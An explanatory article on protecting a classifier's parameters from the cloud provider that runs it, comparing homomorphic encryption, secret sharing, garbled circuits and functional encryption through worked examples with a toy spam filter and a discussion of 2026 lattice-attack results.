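# Hiding a Classifier's Parameters from the Cloud That Runs It: Encryption, Obfuscation and Their Cost

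## The problem: a secret classifier on someone else's computer

A classifier is a trained program that assigns an input to a category, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Many organisations run their classifiers on machines rented from a cloud provider, which can read the data on those machines. An organisation that wants to keep its parameters secret must therefore protect them from the provider or run the classifier on its own machines.

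In *Securing machine learning models*, a report for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin (2020) consider an email provider with a classifier that picks out spam and malicious attachments. The provider would like a cloud company to run the classifier without learning its parameters, and perhaps without reading the emails either. So it sends its material in protected form, pays for the traffic and the cloud's machines, and waits for the answers. If this takes more money and time overall than setting up its own system, the provider will run the classifier itself.

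That rule limits how much any protection can cost. An owner who runs the classifier in-house, on hardware they control, needs no defence against a cloud provider, so protected cloud use has to cost less than running in-house. The overhead factor is the cost of running a task with protection divided by the cost of running the same task without it. A classifier that costs $1 a day unprotected and $50 a day protected has an overhead factor of 50. The break-even point is the overhead factor, or the volume of work, at which protected cloud use costs the same as running in-house.

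### What a classifier computes

At the centre of a classifier is its decision function, the formula that turns an input into a score or a category. The simplest kind is linear:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here x is the input written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The dot means multiplying each input number by its weight and adding up the products. A score above zero puts the input in one category, and a score below zero puts it in the other.

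Take an invented spam filter that looks at three things in an email: how often the word "winner" occurs, how often the word "meeting" occurs, and how many links there are. Let its weights be w = (3, −2, 5) and its bias b = −4. An email with one "winner", four "meetings" and two links is x = (1, 4, 2), and its score is

$$3 \cdot 1 + (-2) \cdot 4 + 5 \cdot 2 - 4 = 1$$

The score is positive, so the email falls in the positive class, spam. The four numbers 3, −2, 5 and −4 are all that must be kept secret. A spammer who has them can see that adding one more "meeting" lowers the score by two, to −1, and gets the email through. Goss and colleagues warn that an adversary with the parameters can likewise keep altering a malicious attachment until the classifier passes it.

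Working spam filters often use the same kind of calculation with more terms. *Pretzel* (Gupta, Fingler and colleagues, 2016) builds a private email filter on three standard methods: naive Bayes, logistic regression and support vector machines. These methods choose their weights differently in training, but all of them compute a weighted sum in use. A neural network stacks such sums in layers. Each layer computes many of them and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as max(0, y), before passing the results to the next layer. The nonlinear function is harder to compute under encryption than the sums are. Homomorphic encryption, the best-known way of computing on encrypted numbers, normally provides addition and multiplication, which are all a weighted sum needs. Taking a maximum requires a comparison, so designers often replace it with a polynomial that approximates it.

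### Who is involved, and what the host can read

The model owner, here the email provider, is the party whose parameters are secret. The host is the cloud provider that runs the classifier. The user supplies an input and wants an answer. If the method encrypts the classifier's output, the key-holder is whoever can decrypt it. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, an email provider that submits its customers' mail for checking is the owner, user and key-holder.

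The host must not hold the decryption key. In every homomorphic scheme that Goss and colleagues considered, anyone with the key that decrypts the result could also recover the encrypted weights. A host that runs an encrypted spam filter therefore cannot tell which emails are spam, and has to send each encrypted answer back to someone who holds the key.

Goss and colleagues assume an adversary who can open any file on the system, which they consider realistic because a cloud provider's system administrator may well have that access. Such a person can also run the classifier on inputs they choose and watch the machine's memory while it works. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for a hosted AI product, similarly describes the infrastructure provider as "highly privileged" and able to read anything in the host's memory without special hardware. Large classifiers run on graphics processors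 (GPUs), and according to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights travel between the main machine and the GPU unencrypted and in regular patterns, and someone with physical access can record them in transit.

Encrypting the file that holds the weights protects them in transit and on disk, but not once the classifier starts. The program must decrypt the weights into memory because an ordinary processor needs their actual values to multiply them by the inputs. From then on, anyone who can read the memory can read the weights.

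*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) found 1,468 Android apps that contained machine-learning models, 41% of which stored the models with no protection. Sun and colleagues then ran apps that did encrypt their models, searched the memory for decrypted copies, and extracted models from 66% of these apps. The attack worked even on some apps whose developers had encrypted the model file several times or had encrypted the code as well. Although the study looked at phones, its result applies in principle to clouds, because a phone's owner, like a cloud host, has full control of the machine. If anything, the result understates the danger, because the researchers deliberately kept their attack simple. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which someone with privileged access intercepts the function that loads a model and copies the model.

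### Hiding the input and hiding the weights

"Private" or "encrypted" inference (inference means applying a trained model to a new input) can refer to two goals, and whether a published result is useful to the email provider depends on which one it achieves.

In the toy example, hiding the input means that the user encrypts (1, 4, 2) and sends it to a host that holds 3, −2, 5 and −4 unencrypted. Hiding the weights means that the owner encrypts 3, −2, 5 and −4, and the host computes with them without being able to read them. A system can hide either or both. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats the two as independent aims that need separate designs.

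Most published work on encrypted inference protects the client's input rather than the model's weights. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) write in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* that most earlier encrypted neural networks encrypt only the input and leave the weights in plaintext on the server. The server also holds plaintext weights in *Cerium* (2025), a framework for large encrypted models on several GPUs, and the threat model in *EI-DDLGN* (2026) includes the sentence "We do not consider model confidentiality." *FHEON* (2025) mentions that its software could be extended to encrypted weights but does not develop the idea.

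Even a system designed for an untrusted cloud may leave the weights exposed to it. In *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a third-party cloud runs only the last step of an image classifier, a linear function like the toy one, while a trusted machine nearby prepares the input and keeps the secret key. *PRICE* lists the raw images, the numbers extracted from them and the key as things the cloud must not see, but it does not list the weights.

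Much of the confusion comes from papers that promise to keep the weights secret, but only from the user. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, describes the standard set-up, in which a client has an input, a server has a neural network, and neither should learn what the other has. In *eNNclave*, Schlögl and Böhme (2020) consider a spam-detection firm that regards its classifier as intellectual property and whose customers would rather not hand over their email. Gupta and colleagues likewise hide the email from the provider and the filter's parameters from the customer. Both the standard set-up and Gupta's assume that the model owner runs its own server. If it rents the server, the promise of secrecy does not cover the company it rents from. Schlögl and Böhme instead run the secret part of the classifier on the customer's own machine,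 in a protected area of the processor that the customer cannot read.

Even Goss and colleagues, whose concern is the weights, at one point fail to separate protecting the weights from protecting the user's data. They describe research on encrypted inference as an effort to encrypt a trained model's parameters, but attribute its popularity partly to the sensitivity of the user's data, which is a reason to encrypt that data rather than the parameters.

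Some work does fit the email provider's situation. In *PrivDNN*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "data encryption approach" from a "model encryption approach". In the second, the owner encrypts the model and sends it to another party, who runs it and returns an encrypted result that only the owner can decrypt. Ren and colleagues imagine that party as a customer, such as a hospital, but if it is a cloud provider instead, the arrangement is the same as Sandia's. *SONNI* (2025) fits the email provider even more closely. A separate server does the computing, and the model must stay secret from both the server and the client. The client and the model provider each hold a key, so neither can decrypt alone.

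Speed records for encrypted inference are therefore usually set while hiding the inputs, not the weights. The email provider can learn something from them about how fast encrypted arithmetic has become, but not how much computation it would take to hide the weights.

### Four ways to hide the weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read. The host adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, and the key-holder decrypts the result to get the same answer the plain numbers would have given. In the toy case, the host would receive encryptions of 3, −2, 5 and −4 and send back an encryption of 1.

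Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several machines so that no single machine sees the secret. For example, the owner might share the weight 3 between two hosts by giving one 10 and the other −7, though real schemes pick the shares at random from a fixed range. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Information-Theoretically Secure Distributed Machine Learning*, an attacker who captures one share provably cannot recover the model, but hosts that pool their shares can recover it.

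Software obfuscation rewrites a program or its weights so that the program still works but is hard to understand. One variety, weight disguise, leaves the code readable but permutes, scales or mixes the weights.

Trusted hardware is a processor that encrypts memory so that even the host's operating system cannot read it, and proves to a remote party what software it is running. The weights are unencrypted inside the processor's protected area, so their owner relies on the chip maker's engineering rather than on a mathematical proof about the computation.

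In homomorphic encryption, an encrypted number, or ciphertext, contains a small random error called noise. Mann and colleagues explain that every operation increases the noise, and that beyond a certain threshold the ciphertext may decrypt to a wrong answer. A slow step called bootstrapping reduces the noise so that the host can keep computing with the ciphertext. If the calculation is short and known in advance, the designer can choose encryption settings that keep the noise below the threshold without bootstrapping. A linear classifier's calculation is short enough for this, but a deep network's usually isn't.

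The host also needs an evaluation key, which is public and lets it compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them. These keys can be large. Nguyen and colleagues cite an encrypted image classifier that needed 6.91 gigabytes just for the evaluation keys that move numbers around inside a ciphertext.

### Sandia's three requirements and the position in 2020

Goss and colleagues set three requirements for any method. First, the protected classifier must be correct, giving approximately the same output as the original for every legitimate input. Second, it must be secure, so that an adversary finds it hard to work out the parameters. The adversary may know the type of classifier, because Goss and colleagues consider a model sensitive only in combination with its parameters. They also accept that someone with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, always learns something and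 can rebuild many models with enough queries. The host should therefore learn little beyond what black-box access would reveal. Third, the method must require little computation, as the email provider's cost rule illustrates.

Goss and colleagues found no method that met all three. The most secure methods, usually cryptographic ones, were often too slow to be feasible. Obfuscation was fast, but a sophisticated adversary could get around it, especially one who knew which technique the owner had used. However, OpenMLSys' *Security Protection of Models*, a textbook chapter, recommends obfuscation because it has low overhead and needs no special hardware, and asserts that attackers will not understand an obfuscated model even if they obtain it. The chapter describes the procedure but gives no proof and reports no attempted attack, so Goss and colleagues are more convincing on security.

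Their verdict has limitations too. It rests mainly on a review of published methods, and their own speed tests covered only one multi-party framework, with all the parties emulated on one machine. They don't devote a chapter to trusted hardware. The verdict also dates from 2020, and since then encryption has become faster and researchers have continued to propose disguises and attack them.

*From Models to Services* (2026) still puts the latency of cryptographic inference orders of magnitude above that of plaintext inference. But that comparison concerns large language models, and the email provider may not need one. The toy filter takes three multiplications and three additions. A real one takes thousands, which is still very little work for a computer, so an overhead factor that would make a large network too slow to use might be acceptable for a linear filter.

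## What the proofs say about homomorphic encryption of the weights

To run an encrypted spam filter, the host has to compute a weighted sum from weights it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible with four algorithms, which Goss and colleagues set out:

- Key generation produces a public encryption key, a secret decryption key and an evaluation key. A security parameter fixes how much work an attacker should face.
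- Encryption turns a number into a ciphertext with the public key. It is random, so encrypting the same number twice gives two different ciphertexts.
- Evaluation takes a function f, the evaluation key and encryptions of some numbers, and produces an encryption of f applied to those numbers.
- Decryption recovers the number from a ciphertext with the secret key.

The email provider generates the keys, encrypts its weights once, and uploads the ciphertexts and the evaluation key. The host runs the evaluation algorithm for each email and sends back a ciphertext, which the provider decrypts with the secret key it kept.

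The function f normally has to consist of additions, subtractions and multiplications. In principle these are enough for any computation, because they can reproduce a computer's logic gates. On single bits, multiplication gives AND, addition gives XOR, and adding 1 gives NOT. A scheme that allows any number of additions and multiplications is fully homomorphic, and Craig Gentry published the first one in 2009.

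The security proofs are reductions. They show that anyone who could distinguish encryptions of two different numbers noticeably better than by guessing could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable. A host that cannot solve that problem cannot tell encryptions of 3, −2, 5 and −4 from encryptions of four zeros.

### The toy filter under Paillier encryption

A linear filter does not need a fully homomorphic scheme. Paillier encryption, which is older and simpler, can add encrypted numbers but cannot multiply them together. Its public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt m, the owner picks a random number r and computes

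$$\mathrm{Enc}(m) = (1+N)^m \cdot r^N \bmod N^2$$

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of (1 + N), so the product encrypts the sum of the two messages. For the same reason, raising a ciphertext to the power k gives an encryption of k times the message. A host that has Enc(w) and Enc(b) and can read the email's numbers x can therefore compute the encrypted score:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(3)^1 \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(-2)^4 \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(5)^2 \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(-4) = \mathrm{Enc}(3 - 8 + 10 - 4) = \mathrm{Enc}(1)$$

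In an example with small primes, 5 and 7, N is 35 and N² is 1,225. Negative numbers have N added to them, so −2 becomes 33 and −4 becomes 31. If the owner's random choices are 2, 3, 4 and 6, the encrypted weights and bias are 683, 992, 674 and 286. The host computes 683 × 992⁴ × 674² × 286, divides by 1,225, and sends the remainder, 773, to the owner. The owner, who knows the primes, raises 773 to the 12th power (12 is the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1) and again takes the remainder after division by 1,225, which is 421. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 12. Multiplying by 3, the inverse of 12 modulo 35, gives 36, which is 1 modulo 35. The score is therefore 1, so the classifier labels the email spam.

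Anyone can factor 35, but a real N has more than 600 digits. Real weights are also fractions, so the owner first multiplies them all by a fixed number, such as 1,000, and rounds the results to whole numbers.

This covers more classifiers than the toy example suggests. Besides the usual spam-filtering methods, ridge and lasso classification and linear discriminant analysis also reduce to w · x + b, according to Goss and colleagues' catalogue of decision functions. Models that also use products of inputs, such as the number of links times the number of "winners", fit too, because the host can read the inputs and multiply them before computing on any ciphertexts. Decision trees do not fit, because they compare inputs with secret thresholds, and neither do neural networks.

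The drawback is that the host sees the email, or at least the numbers drawn from it, and learns which features the filter uses. In the toy case it would know that "winner", "meeting" and links matter, though not how much or in which direction. The owner also has to decrypt a result for every email. Decrypting a full-size Paillier ciphertext takes far more arithmetic than computing the score of an unencrypted linear filter, even one with thousands of weights.

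### Learning with errors, noise and bootstrapping

Most fully homomorphic schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, define it with a secret list of numbers s and a modulus q. The attacker sees many random lists a₁, a₂ and so on, each with the value

$$b_i = a_i \cdot s + e_i \bmod q$$

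where each eᵢ is a small random error, and has to find s. Without the errors this would be a set of linear equations, and the elimination method taught in school would solve it. With them, elimination keeps adding and multiplying the errors until they swamp the answer.

The same equation can hide a message. Let q be 1,000, let the secret be the single number 123, and let each message be a digit, multiplied by 100 to leave room for the error. To encrypt 3, the owner picks a random a, say 456, and an error of 4, and computes 456 × 123 + 4 + 300. Modulo 1,000 this is 392, so the ciphertext is (456, 392). To decrypt it, the owner subtracts 456 × 123 from 392 modulo 1,000, gets 304, and rounds to 300, which stands for 3. An encryption of 5 made with a = 271 and an error of −3 is (271, 830). The host can add the two ciphertexts without knowing the secret, which gives (727, 222). The owner decrypts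 this to 801, which rounds to 800 and stands for 8.

The errors have also been added, so 4 and −3 have become 1. If the total error exceeds 50, rounding gives the wrong digit. Multiplication increases the error more than addition does. When the host multiplies a ciphertext containing 100m₁ + e₁ by one containing 100m₂ + e₂, the result includes m₁e₂ and m₂e₁, so each error is multiplied by the other message. The product also depends on the square of the secret, which makes the ciphertext longer. A step called relinearisation uses the evaluation key to return it to its normal length.

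Bootstrapping, the slow step that reduces the noise, works by running the decryption algorithm under encryption. The host's evaluation key includes an encryption of the secret key, s. The host treats the two numbers in a noisy ciphertext as known constants and computes "subtract a times s, then round" on the encrypted s. The output is a new encryption of the same message, with an error that depends on this fixed calculation instead of the earlier ones. The owner must also assume that it is safe to hand out an encryption of a key under that same key. Cryptographers believe this but have not derived it from LWE.

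Real schemes replace the lists of numbers with polynomials, which turns the problem into Ring-LWE and lets one ciphertext carry thousands of numbers in separate slots. CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, is the usual choice for machine learning because it works with decimals. It leaves the encryption error in the message and treats it like a rounding error. As *SONNI* describes, the host can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot in a single operation. It can also rotate the slots within a ciphertext, turning (1, 2, 3, 4) into (2, 3, 4, 1).

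In CKKS the toy filter takes one multiplication and two rotations. One ciphertext holds the weights and bias, (3, −2, 5, −4), and another holds the email, (1, 4, 2, 1), whose last 1 multiplies the bias. Their product is (3, −8, 10, −4). Rotating this by two places and adding gives (13, −12, 13, −12). Rotating that by one place and adding gives (1, 1, 1, 1), so the score appears in every slot.

The decrypted score will be something like 1.00002. That satisfies Sandia's requirement of an approximately correct output, although an email whose true score is almost exactly zero could be misclassified. The stray digits depend on the secret key, so someone who sees enough exact CKKS decryptions can work out the key. A key-holder should therefore round the scores, or add fresh noise to them, before showing them to anyone.

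### From a linear filter to a neural network

Suppose the host runs a neural network and can read the email but not the weights. In the first layer, it multiplies encrypted weights by known inputs, as in the Paillier example. The results are encrypted, and so are the second layer's weights. From then on, the host must multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which Paillier encryption does not support.

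| What the host cannot read | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | ciphertext × known number | ciphertext × known number |
| Weights only | known number × ciphertext | ciphertext × ciphertext |
| Inputs and weights | ciphertext × ciphertext | ciphertext × ciphertext |

When the weights are encrypted, nearly every multiplication is between two ciphertexts, which requires relinearisation and adds more noise than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext. With a deeper network, the host must bootstrap sooner or start with larger ciphertexts. Speed records for encrypted inputs are therefore a poor guide to speed with encrypted weights.

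The nonlinear functions between layers are a problem whichever side the encryption protects. The polynomial y²/2 + y/2 + 1/16 approximates max(0, y) to within 1/16 when y lies between −1 and 1, but at y = −10 it gives about 45 instead of 0. The owner therefore has to keep the values inside the network within a known range, and often retrains the network with the polynomial in place. Better approximations have higher degree and need more multiplications of ciphertexts. An unusual input can still push a value out of range, and the host cannot detect this under encryption.

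The host can see the architecture, because it needs to know the number of layers, their widths and the polynomials between them to evaluate f. Sandia's security requirement allows this, but these proofs do not help an owner who needs to keep the architecture secret.

### Who decrypts the answer

Homomorphic evaluation always outputs a ciphertext, which is useless until someone decrypts it. In the schemes that Goss and colleagues considered, the key that decrypts the output also decrypts the weights. The host stores the encrypted weights, so giving it the key would reveal them. Without the key, the host cannot read the output or act on it. A cloud company could not, for example, delete spam on the provider's behalf.

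If the user has the decryption key, the host can reveal the weights by giving the user an encrypted copy. Secrecy then depends on the two not cooperating, which no theorem about encryption can guarantee. Converting the answer to a different key before releasing it, so that the user's key opens nothing else, would not remove this problem. Homomorphic schemes allow such conversions, but the host would need the conversion material and could use it to convert the weights to the user's key as well.

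Goss and colleagues wanted a classifier that gives its answer unencrypted while its weights stay encrypted. They tried to build a key that they could publish and that would reveal only whether the encrypted result was close to zero or far from it. They started from an LWE scheme by Zvika Brakerski, which encrypts single bits, and adapted it to encrypt messages from −t/2 to t/2. They modified the secret key so that decrypting a message m would produce 2m/t plus a small error, and round the result. With t = 16 and m = 3, for example, 2m/t is 0.375, which rounds to 0 and shows only that m is small.

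The attempt failed partly because the researchers could not find a modified key that kept the error small, a problem they left open. Such a key would not have helped, because an adversary who has it can skip the rounding and work out m from the unrounded value. For example, if that value is 0.385, multiplying it by 8 gives 3.08, so m must be 3. Worse, the evaluation key consists of encryptions of pieces of the secret key, so the limited key would decrypt those too and expose many or all of the secret keys. This rules out limited keys built this way, but does not prove that none can exist. Functional encryption, which issues keys that reveal only one function's output, is another approach to the same goal.

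Another approach is to split the key. *SONNI* examines a set-up in which the client encrypts the input with one key and the model provider encrypts the parameters with another. When the server combines the two, decrypting the result requires both keys. The provider applies its key first, producing a partial decryption that reveals nothing by itself, and the client then completes the decryption. A client who obtains the encrypted weights can no longer decrypt them alone.

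The server can get around this by lying about what it computed, which *SONNI* calls the Silver Platter attack. The server puts the encrypted parameters in the form of a result that needs both keys to decrypt, and sends them out in place of the real answer. The provider applies its key as usual and cannot inspect the result, because the answer is the client's private data. The client then completes the decryption and has the parameters. With the toy filter, the client would receive 3, −2, 5 and −4 instead of a score, and the provider would notice nothing unusual. If the parameters fill several ciphertexts, the server and client repeat the attack for each one.

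*SONNI*'s remedy is to hide test inputs among the real ones. Before the server sees a query, the provider puts random numbers y into some of the slots, adds a random function g of the same form as its own, and shuffles everything. The server computes on all the slots without knowing which are tests. The client must then show that the test slots contain g(y), using a protocol that keeps the client's own answer private. The provider releases its partial decryption of the real answer only if this check succeeds.

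For a model with 32,000 parameters, *SONNI* gives the chance of an undetected theft as 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ when 0.2% of the slots are used for tests. This figure matches the assumption that each stolen parameter has a 0.2% chance of overwriting a test slot, since 0.998 to the power 32,000 is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. By the same calculation, a server that took only 100 parameters would go undetected 82% of the time, and one that took all four numbers of the toy filter, more than 99% of the time. The check therefore protects a large model as a whole much better than any small part of it. A provider worried about partial theft would have to use more slots for tests.

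The provider must also take part in every query, inserting its test values and shuffling encrypted slots. A provider that outsourced the classifier to avoid running its own machines therefore loses some of the benefit.

Our email provider is in an easier position than the provider in *SONNI*. It owns the model, uses it and holds the key, so the host has no client to collude with. The Silver Platter attack would only give the weights to the email provider, which already has them.

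### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only what the host can learn from ciphertexts, not whether it computes the scores correctly. A host that wanted to let spam through could ignore the weights and use the public key to return an encryption of −1 for every email. The provider would decrypt it and see a score that looks legitimate. The provider could check for this by mixing in emails whose scores it has already computed, much as *SONNI* does with its test slots, but the encryption alone does not provide this check.

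A dishonest host can also learn about the weights from what the provider does with the scores it decrypts. Suppose the host has an email account with the provider and sends itself a message. Instead of the real score, it returns Enc(w₁) × Enc(−2), an encryption of the first weight minus 2. The first weight is 3, so the provider decrypts 1 and moves the message to the spam folder. For the next message, the host returns an encryption of the first weight minus 4. The provider decrypts −1, and the message reaches the inbox. The host now knows that the weight lies between 2 and 4, and can halve that interval with each further email. The proof still holds, because it assumes an attacker who never sees the effect of a decryption. The provider can make the attack harder by checking scores with test emails, or by keeping the host from seeing where messages end up.

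Honest outputs also leak the parameters. Goss and colleagues point out that n pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to reconstruct the parameters of a linear regression with n inputs. In the toy filter, an empty email scores −4, which is the bias, and an email with a single "winner" scores −1, so the weight of "winner" is 3. Encryption helps here to the extent that it keeps the host from seeing scores. Anyone who sees exact scores can rebuild a linear filter with a few queries, however good the encryption is.

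### The lattice results of 2026

The proofs also assume that the underlying problem is hard. Anyone who could factor N could solve the problem underlying Paillier encryption, and a large quantum computer could factor N. LWE belongs to lattice cryptography, which researchers developed partly in the hope that it would withstand quantum computers.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of them support the security of such systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind behind Ring-LWE. The attack exploits the lattices' structure. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), that structure makes encryption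 more efficient, and the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored it.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the results in advance. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack solves certain structured problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, in about

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps. Here n is the degree of the ring, or roughly the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank, the number of polynomials in the problem, stays fixed. Earlier attacks took a number of steps exponential in n. If n doubles from 32,768 to 65,536, the exponent of an attack that takes 2 to the power n steps doubles too. The exponent of one that takes n to the power log n rises by only 14%. Enlarging the ring therefore buys much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had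 thought.

CIRG did not find that the attack breaks any system in use. It estimated how many quantum operations the attack would need against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards built on structured lattices, and concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be far too few to break their smallest versions. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

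CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, so any conclusion about it is an inference. CKKS uses rank one and normally uses power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the type the attack targets. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and gain security by raising the rank, whereas designers of homomorphic schemes raise the degree, often to 32,768 or 65,536. The speed-up applies as the degree grows, so in that respect the result is more relevant to encrypted classifiers than to the standards CIRG assessed.

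That does not make CKKS breakable. Ryan describes the degrees at which the attack becomes worthwhile as extremely large, and says the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether it succeeds. Homomorphic schemes differ from the standards in most of these parameters, so CIRG's findings about how much computation it takes to attack the standards do not show whether the homomorphic schemes are safe or at risk. Someone would have to estimate the computation needed to attack CKKS itself.

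Attacks for ordinary computers have also improved slightly. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation, written by ChatGPT at his prompting, of a slightly faster attack on Ring-LWE when the secret consists of zeros and ones. This is somewhat relevant here because homomorphic schemes often use small secrets to limit noise. The attack depends on results from other recent preprints, and Smart disclaims any practical use. For unstructured LWE, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proves that for some settings an attack takes about 2 to the power n/ln ln n steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The gain is small at realistic sizes, since ln ln n is only about 2.4 when n is 65,536.

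Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they have not published them or named the algorithms. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) quotes their joint statement that the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The statement does not establish whether they affect Paillier or CKKS.

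The risk to a model owner depends on how long the weights must stay secret, because the host can keep a copy of the encrypted weights until a better attack or a quantum computer arrives. An owner who retrains a spam filter every month loses little if someone reads the old weights in ten years, but the owner of a classifier used in national security might lose a great deal. CIRG recommends building systems whose operators can quickly replace one scheme with another. Replacing the scheme protects the next set of weights, but not the ciphertexts that the host has already copied. Moving to unstructured lattices would avoid the new attack, but would give up the ring structure that lets one CKKS ciphertext carry thousands of numbers.

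## Other methods with proofs: split computation, functional encryption and provable obfuscation

With homomorphic encryption, the host cannot read the answer it computes, and security depends on mathematical problems that someone may one day solve. Secret sharing divides each weight among several hosts and avoids both difficulties as long as the hosts do not pool their shares.

### Splitting the toy filter between two clouds

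In additive secret sharing, the shares of a number add up to that number modulo some q. Let q be 101. To share the weight 3, the email provider picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 58, for cloud A. Cloud B gets 3 − 58, which is 46 modulo 101. The provider does the same for the other weights and the bias:

| | "winner" | "meeting" | Links | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret value | 3 | −2 | 5 | −4 |
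| Cloud A's share | 58 | 17 | 90 | 71 |
| Cloud B's share | 46 | 82 | 16 | 26 |

Each cloud's row, taken alone, is a list of random numbers that fits every possible set of weights equally well. Goss and colleagues call this security unconditional, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could still only guess. The lattice attacks of 2026 and a future quantum computer therefore don't weaken it.

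Suppose both clouds can read the email (1, 4, 2). Cloud A computes 58 × 1 + 17 × 4 + 90 × 2 + 71, which is 74 modulo 101. Cloud B does the same with its own shares and gets 28. The provider adds 74 and 28 modulo 101 to get the score, 1.

The clouds exchanged no messages. Cryptographers call addition "free" in such schemes because it requires no communication. Each cloud did about as much arithmetic as an unprotected filter, so together they did about twice as much. For a linear filter on readable email, that is far less computation than homomorphic encryption requires.

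The clouds can also act on the answer. If they send each other 74 and 28, both learn that the score is 1 and can delete the email, and neither learns a weight directly. Exact scores would still reveal a linear filter after a few emails, so the clouds should learn only whether the score is above zero. Multi-party protocols can compare shared numbers, which also makes it possible to run decision trees with secret thresholds.

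Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The clouds have to do this if the email is secret too, or in the later layers of a neural network. If a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂, then

$$ab = a_1b_1 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 + a_2b_2$$

Cloud A can compute a₁b₁ and cloud B can compute a₂b₂, but a₁b₂ needs a number from each. In the protocol that Goss and colleagues describe, a third machine, C, picks two random numbers, r and s, and sends r to A and s to B. A then sends a₁ + r to B, and B sends b₂ + s to A. Each machine computes one term of

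$$a_1b_2 = a_1(b_2+s) - s(a_1+r) + rs$$

With a₁ = 4, b₂ = 7, r = 20 and s = 30, A sends 24 and receives 37. Modulo 101, A's term is 47, B's is 88 and C's is 95, and their sum is 28, which is 4 × 7. A and B receive each other's numbers only with a random number added. The three terms are shares of the product, so the machines can keep computing with them.

The arithmetic takes little computation, but the machines have to wait for messages. Each layer of a neural network needs the previous layer's results, so each layer adds at least one exchange of messages.

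Additive sharing also stops working if one cloud goes offline. Shamir secret sharing avoids this by hiding the secret in a polynomial. For the weight 3, the owner might choose f(x) = 3 + 40x modulo 101 and give three clouds the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 43, 83 and 22. Any two of these values are enough to recover the line and therefore f(0) = 3, but one value alone gives no information about the weight. Multiplying two such polynomials doubles the degree, so a scheme in which k shares recover the secret needs at least 2k − 1 machines to multiply two secrets.

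All of this assumes that nobody sees enough shares to rebuild the weights. Goss and colleagues point out that the protocols are insecure on a single device. Renting two machines from one cloud company is hardly better, because an administrator who can read both memories only has to add 58 and 46. The owner needs separate companies, and even then a merger, a shared contractor or an intruder in both systems could bring the shares together. The owner might never find out, because the companies can combine copies of their shares while the filter keeps running normally.

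The email provider could rule out collusion by keeping one set of shares itself. But it would then have to compute, for every email, a weighted sum with as many terms as the one it wanted to outsource, so it might as well run the filter in-house.

### Garbled circuits work once

With a garbled circuit, a single host can do the whole computation and read the answer. The owner first writes the classifier as a circuit of logic gates. For each wire, it picks two random strings, called labels, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then replaces each gate with a table of encrypted output labels. For an AND gate with input wires W and X and output wire Z, the table is:

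| Labels needed to decrypt the entry | Label inside |
|---|---|
| W₀ and X₀ | Z₀ |
| W₀ and X₁ | Z₀ |
| W₁ and X₀ | Z₀ |
| W₁ and X₁ | Z₁ |

The owner shuffles the entries and gives the host only the encrypted ones. With one label for W and one for X, the host can open only one entry. That entry contains a label for Z, which the host uses to open an entry in the next gate without knowing whether the label stands for 0 or 1. The owner leaves the outputs of the last gates unencrypted so the host can read the result.

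Suppose W carries one bit of a secret weight and X carries one bit of the email. The host needs only one label for X to process a single email, but it needs both X₀ and X₁ to process any email it likes. With both, it can open two entries and compare them. If the weight's bit is 0, both entries contain Z₀. If the bit is 1, one contains Z₀ and the other Z₁, so the host can learn the bit by checking whether the two labels match.

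For this reason, Goss and colleagues rejected garbled circuits for a classifier that a host runs at will. The owner could send a fresh circuit for each email, but making one requires encrypting four entries for every gate, which takes more work than running the classifier. Garbled circuits remain useful in other protocols, including some in which two parties compute on each other's secrets.

### Functional encryption

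In functional encryption, the holder of a master key can issue a key for one function f, and whoever applies that key to an encryption of x learns f(x) and nothing more about x. If x were the list of weights and f computed a particular email's score from them, the host could read the score without seeing the weights.

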